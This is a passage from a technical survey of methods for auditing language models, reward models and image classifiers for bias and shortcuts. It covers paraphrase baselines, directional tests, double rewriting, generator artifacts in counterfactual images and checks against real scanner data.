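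They also revisited Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain that Logé and colleagues published in 2021. The original audit had found that the now-obsolete GPT-2 Large was more likely to refuse pain treatment to some racial groups, especially Asian men. When they repeated the audit, five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant after correction. In four of them, a matched paraphrase also significantly changed the probability of refusal.

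Race may still have an effect of its own when race edits and paraphrases both produce significant results, because one effect could be larger than the other or point the opposite way. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the race edits directly with the paraphrases for Black and white men and for Asian and white men. They found no evidence that the model treated the non-white patients worse, but they did not make this comparison for Asian and Hispanic men, the pair with the largest gap in the data.

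### Equal flip rates can hide a bias

Rewording can flip decisions in both directions about equally often, while a bias flips more of them in one direction than the other. To separate these effects, a tester could paraphrase 1,000 loan applications, then make a second set by adding a sentence about religion to each original.

| Change to the application | Rejected, then approved | Approved, then rejected | Flip rate | Net change in approvals |
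|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 75 | 75 | 15% | 0 |
| Religion added | 100 | 50 | 15% | +50 |

Comparing the flip rates would suggest that religion has no effect beyond rewording, even though it gained applicants a net 50 approvals. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used on Claude's loan decisions, would detect the effect, because a split as uneven as 100 to 50 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 tests.

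The invented counts are realistic for a small bias. Suppose rewording adds normally distributed noise to each applicant's score, scores are spread evenly around the cutoff, and mentioning religion adds a bonus equal to a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. The bonus causes some new approvals but prevents nearly as many flips to rejection. The flip rate rises only from 15.0% to about 15.5%, while the approval rate rises by 4.7 percentage points. Detecting the half-point rise in flips could take tens of thousands of applications, but 1,000 would be enough to detect the rise in approvals.

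The Jensen-Shannon divergence also ignores direction, since it is the same whether a probability falls from 95% to 85% or rises from 85% to 95%. The MedPerturb tests found that swapping gender did not produce detectably more change than paraphrasing, but they don't show whether the changes favored men or women.

Yang and colleagues did test direction in an experiment on occupations. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and measured the log-odds of "professor", meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". They then swapped the gender terms and fitted

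Δ_i = β·d_i + error

where Δ_i is the difference in log-odds between the swapped biography and its baseline, and d_i is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. For both models, β was about −0.5. A shift of that size would lower a borderline biography's probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few biographies were borderline, so for the larger model the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did.

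Swapping in both directions also protects against a general effect of editing. Suppose any edit lowers the log-odds by 0.3, a swap to female lowers them by another 0.5, and a swap to male raises them by 0.5. The totals are −0.8 and +0.2. With equal numbers of each swap, the general effect cancels out because β is half the difference between the totals, or −0.5.

Their retest of DiscrimEval is harder to interpret because its tests did not account for the direction of each shift. DiscrimEval is a set of yes/no decisions about people that Tamkin and colleagues created in 2023 to measure discrimination. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 changes to race, gender or age had a significant effect compared with a matched paraphrase. But a model that consistently favored Black applicants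 could produce an average rise of 1.00, and the tests could not distinguish this from random shifts that cancel out. Comparing the average rise with the average shift under the paraphrases would have been more informative.

Rewording alone can also shift decisions in one direction. In the Q-Pain experiment, adding "This patient record has been reviewed." significantly shifted GPT-2's average probability of refusal for all eight groups. A directional test therefore also needs a baseline. The tester can subtract the net change under paraphrasing from the net change under the attribute edit, or rewrite both versions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

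### Wording that always comes with one group

A directional test cannot separate an attribute's effect from that of wording that always accompanies it. American texts often mention that someone is Black or Asian but seldom that someone is white. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, inserted the names of racial groups into sentences and had models classify the sentences' sentiment. Most models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often than average when the sentences contained the word "white". A directional test would count this as a bias against white people.

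Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect the models were reacting to an unusual phrase, because people rarely write "white president". They did not test this explanation directly. Some of their sentences mentioned white heritage or culture, which have political associations of their own, but the pattern also appeared in other sets of sentences. An ordinary paraphrase would not add the word "white", so it would not reveal the problem.

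Using first names to signal race avoids stating it but raises a similar difficulty. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" in two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked first names from Florida voter records against 12 tokenizers. Among common names, 64.8% of those associated with white men stayed whole in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. Differences in length and frequency did not fully explain the gap between Black and white names.

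Nayeem and Rafiei also built 200 pairs of names from the same racial and gender group, matched for frequency and length, in which one name was a single token and the other was two or three. Partway through their computation, the models gave systematically different weight to words such as "excellent" and "promising" for the two kinds of name. A hiring audit that compares white and Black names may therefore pick up an effect of token splitting along with any effect of race. They do not claim that the splitting causes the difference, since the names may also have differed in how often they appeared in the models' training data.

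An auditor could compare only names with the same number of tokens, but limiting the comparison to single-token names would exclude most Black women's names. Finding an effect of splitting would also not rule out discrimination, because a model that gives lower ratings to people whose names are split into several tokens will disadvantage any group in which such names are common.

### Rewriting twice

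Some attributes, such as length or tone, require a language model to rewrite a whole text, and it may correct spelling mistakes along the way. If the tester compares the rewritten text with the original, only one of the two has the corrections. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. They developed the method for reward models. For an answer y that has the attribute, one rewrite removes it, a second restores it, and the tester compares the two rewritten texts:

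Effect = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

R is the reward model's score, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) are rewrites of y without and with the attribute. The procedure is reversed for answers that lack the attribute. This is the text equivalent of comparing an edited image with a reconstruction.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the misspelled review with the first rewrite, which gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, which gives zero. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite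 error grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, they measured how much a review's length affected a sentiment classifier, and again expected almost no effect. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but became steadily more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

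Reber and colleagues also tested published reward models, and found that the estimated effect of length was much larger when they simply compared the scores of long and short answers, without rewriting, than when they used RATE. They suggest that much of the well-known preference for long answers may come from other differences between the long and short answers in the test data.

The proof that the method works assumes that rewriting errors are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's. The first assumption fails when the rewriter introduces certain wording in only one direction. For instance, when GPT-4o made a text about vegetables negative and then positive again, "popular choices" became "unique and exciting options!" A reward model that favors enthusiastic wording would score the new phrase higher, and the method would count the difference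 as an effect of positive sentiment. Errors that build up with each rewrite don't cancel either, because one text has been rewritten twice and the other only once.

### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that an edit has any effect, a tester can compare it with repeated answers to the same prompt. In the MedPerturb data, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect by that comparison, but 12 of those 14 showed none when compared with a matched paraphrase. A tester who claims that a model is especially sensitive to gender therefore needs to compare the gender edit with a paraphrase. The fixed sentence is too lenient a baseline for long edits. Uncertain and colorful language often had significantly larger effects than the fixed sentence, probably in part because those edits changed far more text.

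A paraphrase can be too strict a baseline if it changes the meaning. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one, which a doctor might consider worse. If the model responds to that difference, it is making a reasonable medical judgment, but the response still counts toward the baseline that a real effect of gender must exceed to be detected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes make their test conservative. Even if changing the patient's gender has no more effect than paraphrasing, a model that changes one diagnosis in seven after a paraphrase is hard to trust.

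To check whether models respond appropriately to an attribute, which none of these baselines shows, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Human raters, reward models and three language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose between the answers in each pair. The language models chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models strongly preferred lists, but people mostly did too, so that preference looks less like a fault.

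Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This figure is harder to interpret because each majority came from only three people. On pairs where people in general are evenly divided, the majority of three is close to random, so even an unbiased model would disagree with it about half the time.

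## Generator artifacts, unintended edits and checks against real images

An image classifier may respond to traces of the generator that people can't see. Testers therefore need a baseline for how much image generation alone changes the classifier's output, just as a paraphrase shows how much rewording alone changes a language model's answers. Several studies from 2026 measured generator traces, and one compared simulated changes with matched real images.

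### How easily a network can tell them apart

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, recreated 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A vision-language model described each photograph, and image generators worked from the descriptions. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the whole set. HunyuanImage 3.0 needed far more computing power, so it recreated only 1,000 photographs. Together, the generators produced 32,200 images with roughly the same content as the real ones.

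The researchers then trained a network to tell the real images from the generated ones. They describe its accuracy as almost perfect, even though many of the generated images look photorealistic to people. A target model may also respond to whatever that network detected.

To find out how misleading generated images could be in the worst case, researchers trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real photographs with reversed labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones. They note that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. But testing it on generated images alone would not reveal the problem.

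They also prove a guarantee for classifiers whose scores change slowly from one image to the next. Let the sign of the score f decide the label, and let L be the most that f can change per unit of distance between images. If the classifier labels a generated image x correctly, it also correctly labels every real image closer to x than

r(x) = min(|f(x)| / L, |f\*(x)| / L\*)

where f\* is the true log-odds of the label and L\* is the most that f\* can change per unit of distance. For example, if f(x) is 2 and L is 4, the first term is 0.5. The classifier's extra error on real images, compared with the best possible classifier, is then at most the share of real images that lie outside this distance from every correctly labeled generated image. The guarantee is weak for ordinary image classifiers because L is large: as the adversarial example earlier showed, changing every pixel by an invisible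 amount can move the score a long way.

In practice, networks that made more errors on generated images generally made more on real photographs. The researchers trained 90 networks of 14 types on generated images and tested them on new generated images and on real photographs. A straight line accounted for up to 92% of the variation between networks (r² = 0.92, for Qwen-Image). The wide variety of designs probably strengthened the correlation, since a poor design does badly on any images. The networks had also learned from generated images, while the target models in most probes learned from real ones. The correlation suggests that generated images can rank very different networks, but it doesn't show that they reveal the same shortcuts as real images.

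### Missing texture and added polish

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that make generated images different from real ones. They used generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training images for 200 ImageNet categories, trained classifiers on these images and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was just the category name, newer generators tended to produce worse training data, although their images followed prompts more closely.

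To separate texture from shape, the researchers trained one classifier on patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's shape, and another on depth maps, which contain no texture. Using generated instead of real training images hurt the texture classifier much more than the shape classifier. Detailed captions improved the shapes but hardly helped the textures.

Part of the problem arises before a generator produces anything. Many diffusion models use an autoencoder to compress an image, work on the compressed version, and then expand it again. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through three such autoencoders with no editing step, trained a ResNet-50 on the reconstructed images, and tested it on photographs that had not been through an autoencoder. They repeated the experiment with filters that kept only fine detail or only coarse structure.

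| Training photographs | Unfiltered | Fine detail only | Coarse structure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| SDXL autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Flux autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Compression lowered accuracy by about 14 points when the classifier had only fine detail to work with, and by less than two when it had only coarse structure. An edited image therefore differs from the untouched original in fine detail as well as in the edited attribute. Reconstruction hardly changed the accuracy of classifiers trained on ordinary photographs in the LANCE experiments, but a medical classifier that depends on faint lines could be more sensitive.

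Adamkiewicz and colleagues also measured how well generated images represent the variety of real ones. Density counts how many generated images fall close to real ones, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. If 1,000 generated pictures of dogs all resemble the same 20 of 100 real photographs, density is high but coverage is only 20%. Several newer generators showed this pattern when the prompt was only a category name. Classifiers trained on real photographs found these images relatively easy to classify, which fits the earlier finding that a classifier made far fewer errors on generated flies than on photographed ones. A test set made from short prompts can therefore miss failures on less typical examples.

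Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, measured differences that people can put into words. They captioned real photographs and had four generators make a new image from each caption, which gave 1,712 test pairs. For each of 168 visual cues, they used CLIP to score how well an image matched one description as opposed to its opposite, such as sharp detail as opposed to blurry detail. They then calculated an effect size:

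d = average change from real to generated / standard deviation of that change

Generated images scored higher for a background streaked by camera movement (d = 1.03), clean rendering of low light (0.90) and clean framing (0.83). They scored lower for the texture of instant film (−0.71) and a documentary look (−0.69). If the changes were normally distributed, a d of 1.03 would mean the cue rose in about 85% of pairs. Overall, the scores shifted toward a more polished photograph. The individual labels are less certain, because the cues overlap and depend on how CLIP encodes the descriptions.

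A detector of generated images that used only the scores for the 168 named cues had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.921 for one that used CLIP's full internal representation. So a tester who matched real and generated images on every named cue would probably still leave differences that a network could detect.

These pairs share only a caption, so they are better evidence about test sets generated from text than about edited photographs. An edit usually keeps more of the original, including its imperfections, but it may also change an attribute that should stay the same.

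### Attribute amplification

If a generator makes a requested change too faintly, its developers can train it further, rewarding it when a classifier recognizes the requested attribute. This strengthens the edit but can also exaggerate attributes that nobody asked to change. Xia and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Mitigating Attribute Amplification in Counterfactual Image Generation*, using a causal model that edits chest X-rays.

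Suppose a woman's X-ray shows a small pleural effusion, and a classifier used in this extra training gives the effusion a probability of 0.60. A tester asks the generator for the same X-ray with the sex changed to male. If training rewarded images for which the classifier gives every attribute a probability near 0 or 1, the generator may also enlarge the effusion until its probability is 0.95. A disease model's prediction will then rise, correctly, because the effusion is larger, but the tester may conclude that the model uses sex as a shortcut.

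Guidance can cause amplification without further training. In a causal generator, guidance strengthens a description that includes the attributes that should stay the same, so a single weight exaggerates them too. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* gives the edited attributes a separate weight from the others. In tests on celebrity faces, this kept edits to smiling, apparent gender and age strong while substantially reducing the exaggeration of other attributes. CFG++, a modified form of guidance, still exaggerated other attributes until the researchers combined it with separate weights.

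Amplification also affects the choice of control. If the tester reconstructs the original with the same guidance as the edit, the effusion should grow in both images, and much of the exaggeration cancels. Turning guidance off for the reconstruction would make the control look more faithful to the original, but it would be a worse baseline because the exaggeration would remain in the measured effect.

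### Benchmarks for counterfactual generators

A good benchmark should reveal such faults before a tester relies on a generator. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) supplements composition and effectiveness with measures of realism and minimality. For realism, it uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two collections of images. With only one feature, the formula would be

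FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation among real images (r) and generated ones (g). A low FID means that the collections resemble each other. It does not mean that each edited image still shows the same patient, because FID never compares an image with its own original.

Minimality measures whether an edit changed only the requested attribute. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) estimates it from distances in a latent space. An edited image should move away from its original class, but no farther than real images of the new class. This can detect an exaggerated edit that would score well on effectiveness. However, a small distance doesn't show which features changed, and the target model could be using one of them.

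Stammel and colleagues report that generators based on a hierarchical variational autoencoder did better than the alternatives in this benchmark. According to *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024), composition, effectiveness and reversibility cannot identify the best generator unless one generator scores best on all three.

### Explaining one black box with another

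In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using a generator at all, because the GAN or diffusion model used to explain a classifier is also a black box. A visible change might reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about typical images, or a fault in the search.

Their alternative needs only the classifier and a collection of existing images. It begins with images that the classifier labels diseased. A program called ReX covers different parts of each image with a blank value and records how the classifier responds. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of pixels that preserves the label when everything else is blank. A complete explanation must also be necessary, so blanking it in the original image changes the label. To turn an image labeled healthy into one labeled diseased,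 a second program works as follows:

1. It finds the most similar image among those labeled diseased, using differences between pixels.
2. It takes the pixel values from that image's explanation, removes duplicates and sorts them.
3. It marks a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the explanation's center in the other image.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle toward the nearest stored value, and then further along the list, until the label changes or the image is too far from the original.
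5. If the label has not changed, it tries a larger rectangle. After a success, it can smooth the edges.

The method always gives the same result for the same inputs, and a doctor can choose where to put the rectangle. Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labeled negative. With complete explanations, it changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on a standard perceptual scale. It changed the label of 67% of the skin photographs within a looser limit of 0.48.

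The GAN and the diffusion model used for comparison usually changed the images much more. The GAN's outputs were also far more alike than the originals. This supports the objection, since a generator that turns different patients' scans into nearly the same picture reveals little about why the classifier labeled each scan as it did. But the researchers trained both generators with default settings on small datasets, one from only 110 patients. The results may not apply to a generator trained on hundreds of thousands of X-rays.

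The comparison also favors methods that make small changes, and an adversarial pattern could change the label with an even smaller edit. Sorting the stored pixel values discards their arrangement, so the method transfers brightness from a diseased image but not the shape or texture of a tumor. A changed label therefore shows that the classifier responds to brightness at that location. Kelly and colleagues don't regard unrealistic edits as a flaw, because an auditor should want to know whether a change unrelated to disease can produce a diagnosis. They haven't yet tested whether doctors find the images useful.

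Even without a generator, the result depends on the blank value, the distance measure and the rectangle, and ReX's explanations come from partly blanked images that no scanner would produce. A small rectangle also can't simulate a different scanner or a patient of another sex, so testing those changes still requires a generator and some way to check it against real images.

### Simulated scanners and real ones

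Stammel and colleagues made that check with classifiers for chest X-rays and mammograms. They trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, either Philips or IDC, and tested them on real X-rays from the other's. They also used their causal generator to redraw the original test images as if they came from the other manufacturer's scanners. If the simulation worked, the classifiers' performance would change by the same amount on the redrawn images as on the real ones.

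The real images came from different patients, so the researchers matched the two groups by age and the share with pneumonia. They trained 18 classifiers, using three random seeds for each of three network types in both directions of the scanner change. They measured average precision, which is 1 if a classifier ranks every pneumonia case above every image without pneumonia. Similar experiments changed the patients' recorded sex, or sex and scanner together. For mammograms, they trained breast density classifiers on images from one scanner model and tested them on images from three others.

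As a baseline, they altered the original images with five simple operations: gamma correction (which mainly shifts the midtones), contrast, brightness, sharpening and blur. The table shows how closely each kind of simulated change in performance followed the real one. For mammograms, they say only that the simple operations had weaker correlations.

| Change | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple operation | Direction correct, generated images |
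|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The chest X-ray classifiers did worse when they moved to Philips images but better when they moved to IDC images, and the generated images reproduced both changes. This is good evidence that the generator does more than damage images, since damage could hardly explain the improvement on IDC. Some damage could still have added to the drop on Philips, because Stammel and colleagues compared the generated images with the originals instead of with reconstructions.

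Predicted changes can correlate highly with the real ones and still be the wrong size. For the move to Philips, the mean error in the predicted change in average precision was 0.017 for the generated images and at least 0.041 for the simple operations. For the move to IDC, blur was marginally more accurate than the generated images (0.031 compared with 0.032). The mammogram simulation underestimated some of the real drops, especially for the Senograph 2000D scanner. Its mean error there was 0.031 on the AUC scale, hardly better than the 0.033 from gamma correction.

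The simple operations may also have been at a disadvantage because Stammel and colleagues applied each one at a single strength in every experiment, and they acknowledge that the best strength probably varies. They present the operations as typical stress tests, not as the best possible predictors.

### Which classifier is more robust?

A hospital choosing between classifiers needs to know which one will cope best with its scanner. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

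τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For the scanner change on chest X-rays, τ was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for the best simple operation. But much of the 0.49 could come from mixing the two directions. The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, and 81 of them combine a classifier that moved to Philips with one that moved to IDC. If every classifier that moved to Philips got worse and every one that moved to IDC got better, both in reality and in the simulation, the real and simulated orders would match for all 81 pairs. τ would then average 81/153 = 0.53 even if the simulation ranked the classifiers within each direction at random.

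The reported 0.49 is no higher than that. The result is strong evidence that the simulation can predict whether a change of scanner helps or hurts, but not that it can pick the most robust of nine classifiers facing the same change. The evidence for the latter is a little better when scanner and sex change together. The reported τ is then 0.83, compared with the 0.77 that would result from ordering the four combinations perfectly and the classifiers within each at random.

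The observations are also not independent, because the classifiers share designs, training procedures and test images. In the smallest group, nine classifiers were tested on the same 910 real X-rays, only 65 of which showed pneumonia. If those 65 patients were unusual, all nine results would shift together. Stammel and colleagues therefore report no p-values.

Most importantly, the generator was trained on images from every scanner, including the target scanners, and from both sexes, though not on images from the test patients. Because the generator doesn't need disease labels, the method can help a hospital that has many images from a new scanner but few diagnoses to go with them. The experiment gives no evidence that the method can predict performance on a scanner whose images were not in the generator's training data.

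Groups matched by age and disease can still differ in other ways. If one scanner served sicker patients, the generator could learn signs of their illness as part of that scanner's appearance. The simulated and real results would then agree partly because both included this difference between patients. Stammel and colleagues similarly note that editing sex in an image may change anatomy, image acquisition and other cues that accompany recorded sex in the data.

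### What each check catches

Few testers can assemble matched groups of real patients for every attribute, so most rely on a combination of cheaper checks.

| Check | What it catches or prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Changes outside the chosen region | Unintended changes inside it |
| Human review | Visible errors and unrequested features | Faint artifacts and features nobody looks for |
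| Unedited control | Artifacts that appear with or without the edit | Unintended edits and artifacts of the edit itself |
| Second generator | Faults peculiar to one generator | Faults that both generators share |
| Real photographs | Findings that depend on generated images | Rare cases and other differences between the groups |

A mask is most useful when the tester knows which cue the generator is likely to disturb. RadEdit, for example, uses a mask to protect chest drains. If the generator works on compressed images, a mask may protect less than it appears to, because the autoencoder also redraws the area outside the edit. Pasting the original pixels back into that area prevents this but can leave a seam.

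Human reviewers found that RoentMod had added enlarged hearts to X-rays. A mask or an unedited control might not have revealed this. Human review works best when reviewers record everything they see, not just whether the requested change is present, but they can't be expected to notice the loss of fine detail that an autoencoder causes.

An unedited control should go through every step of the edit except changing the attribute. *Causal-Adapter*, for example, converts the image to noise and back but keeps the attribute's original value. This removes the autoencoder's damage from the comparison.

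A second generator is a stronger check if it works differently from the first. The three autoencoders tested by Adamkiewicz and colleagues lost almost the same amount of fine detail, so a finding that holds after a switch from SDXL to Flux could still depend on that loss. Willi and colleagues found much larger differences between families of generator. When they trained a detector on images from diffusion models and tested it on a collection made mostly by GANs, its average precision fell from 0.92 to 0.42, where guessing would give about 0.5. A GAN and a diffusion model are therefore less likely to mislead a classifier in the same way, though they may still make the same unintended edits if their training photographs were similar.

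Planted shortcuts, such as those used to test FastDiME, show whether the probe responds to a known shortcut, but not whether its findings on an ordinary classifier are correct.

Real images provide the strongest check because they contain no generator artifacts. The 3DB paper describes rebuilding simulated scenes with physical objects, which also let the testers keep most of the scene the same. Images from the web or a hospital archive offer less control, and small samples can easily miss a real effect. If a probe suggests that a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% when a cue is missing, a tester needs about 100 real images with the cue and 100 without it to have an 80% chance of confirming the drop. For a drop from 90% to 85%, the tester needs nearly 700 of each. Testers may be unable to find that many for the rare combinations that led them to generate images, such as a chest drain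 without a collapsed lung.

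## Attributes that no probe tests

Real images can confirm a shortcut only after a probe has found it. For that to happen, a person or program has to propose the attribute, the generator has to change it successfully, and the test has to be large enough to detect the effect:

P(found) = P(proposed) × P(generated, if proposed) × P(detected, if generated)

Suppose a classifier relies on five shortcuts. For each one, the tester has a 40% chance of listing it, the generator then has a 50% chance of editing it properly, and the test then has a 60% chance of detecting the effect. The chance of finding each shortcut is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%, so the chance of missing all five is 0.88⁵ = 53%.

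A clean result is therefore weak evidence. If a hospital initially thinks the classifier is equally likely to have these five shortcuts or none, and the test never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of the five shortcuts only from 50% to 0.53/(1 + 0.53) = 35%. A larger test that raised the chance of detection from 60% to 95% would raise the chance of finding a given shortcut only from 12% to 19%. No improvement in the generator or the test can raise it above 40%, because the other 60% of shortcuts are not on the list.

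The calculation assumes that the five shortcuts are found or missed independently. If they are similar enough that the generator fails on all of them together, a clean result is even more likely.

### Where the list comes from

People tend to list attributes they already know to be sensitive or that have caused trouble before, such as race, sex and chest drains. Language models can widen these lists. Arcuschin and colleagues gave a language model only 30 inputs, and it proposed the language and formality attributes that earlier manual analyses had not covered.

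A long list of attributes may still include few distinct kinds. Of the 13 attributes with unverbalized effects in the hiring task, 12 were versions of gender or race, such as different pronouns or first names. The lists also varied between target models, even though the language model that wrote them never saw a target model's answers. Repeating the proposal step might therefore turn up new attributes with little effort.

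Each attribute added to the list makes the effects of the others harder to detect, because the correction for multiple tests becomes stricter. Suppose an attribute raises acceptances by 3 percentage points, near the low end of the hiring effects, and the decision differs in 14% of pairs. With the 1,336 résumés in the hiring set, a test of that attribute alone would detect the effect about 83% of the time. If it were one of 100 attributes tested, the chance would fall to about 29%, and the tester would need about 3,100 résumés to bring it back to 83%.

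### DiffEx

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, automated the list for image classifiers. Their method, DiffEx, has four steps:

1. A vision-language model receives a few images of one kind, such as birds, and returns a hierarchy of attributes. "Beak" might be at the top, "beak shape" below it and "hooked" at the bottom.
2. Stable Diffusion XL, with an existing editing tool, applies an attribute to a set of images.
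3. The program scores the attribute by how much it changes the classifier's average output.
4. It keeps the top-level groups with the largest effects, adds their sub-attributes, and keeps a new combination only if its effect is larger than that of the combination it extends.

The score for attribute s is

I(s) = |(1/N) Σ C(g(x_i, s)) − (1/N) Σ C(x_i)|

where C is the classifier's output for the label in question and g(x_i, s) is image x_i after the edit.

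The fourth step saves many edits but can discard a shortcut before testing it. DiffEx found that eyeglasses made an age classifier less likely to answer "young", while hairbands made it more likely. If both were in a group called "accessories" and the editor added one or the other at random, their effects could cancel. The program would then drop the group without testing eyeglasses separately.

The score also lacks a reconstruction control, so the effect of editing itself can inflate an attribute's score or cancel it.

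Kazimi and colleagues applied DiffEx to classifiers of faces, animals, leaves, retinas, food, clothing and places. They found that a collar made a cat-or-dog classifier more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. For six kinds of image, they list the top ten attributes each, for a total of 60, compared with 32 from StylEx. But DiffEx's list omits at least one attribute that StylEx found, a black tear mark on wild cats. The two methods' retina attributes also come from different classifiers.

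In one study, 35 people saw edited images of birds and chose which of four attributes explained the edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx. The comparison is biased toward DiffEx, because its participants also saw the name that the vision-language model had given the attribute. Another 50 people rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, and gave them about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Some of the measured effects may therefore come from unintended changes. An earlier version, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), acknowledges this problem and adds that the list may omit relevant features, especially in specialized fields.

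### Cues without a common name

StyleSpace coordinates and DiG-IN's image search do not require a list of attributes, but a person still has to recognize what changed. Some cues are barely visible and have no everyday name.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They processed images with six levels of JPEG compression and trained a simple classifier to predict the compression level from those numbers. For some encoders trained to match images with captions, as CLIP is, the classifier was more than 80% accurate, compared with 17% for guessing.

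Such information can be present in an encoder without affecting any decision, so Ramos and colleagues also took 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene from the same angle, with one photograph taken on a modern smartphone and the other on an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner in a collection. An encoder's accuracy could fall from near-perfect to below 85% when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. The test needed no generator, and they did not have to know which trace of the camera mattered.

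Hospitals can do something similar by scanning one tissue slide on several machines. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of this kind in which the scanner affected calibration (how well a model's predicted probabilities match real frequencies), while the AUC remained largely stable. An audit that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

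Such sensitivity is common in pathology models. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) also found scanner bias, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the internal representations of ten models predicted the medical center more accurately than the cancer type. It linked cancer classification errors to images of other cancers from the same center. A tester can discover this sensitivity by comparing centers, even if they can't describe how the slides differ.

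Diffusion editors are poorly suited to testing such cues. *Order within Chaos* (2026) argues that the autoencoder in many of these editors smooths away the noise left by a camera's sensor. If a classifier relies on that noise, the reconstruction and the edited image both lack it, and comparing the classifier's outputs on the two shows no effect. The shortcut would appear only as a difference between its outputs on the original and the reconstruction, which a tester would normally attribute to artifacts.

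### What generators fail to draw

Even if an attribute is on the list, the generator may not be able to produce it. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on prompts for 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, and for matching pairs that often do. A vision-language model scored the images from 0 to 1. Every model scored lower on the rare pairs (0.80 to 0.90) than on the common ones (0.92 to 0.99), though most of the requested content still appeared.

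The losses were larger when the prompts changed a law of nature and described the visible result. One judge's scores fell from 0.81 on ordinary prompts to 0.42 for FLUX.2-dev, and from 0.92 to 0.66 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Few probes need such strange scenes, so the results for rare pairs are more relevant to most testers. Lei and colleagues also tried replacing the names of objects and attributes with descriptions, which might weaken the generator's usual associations. This raised the scores of all ten open models, but only by 0.01 to 0.09.

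Removing a cue can be harder than adding one. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" on eleven generator configurations. Nine did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Averaged over all eleven, success with colors fell from 85.0% on positive prompts to 31.3% on negated ones. Across all kinds of statement, FLUX.2-dev's success fell from 76.3% to 42.6%. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) tested six models and also found that forbidden content often still appears.

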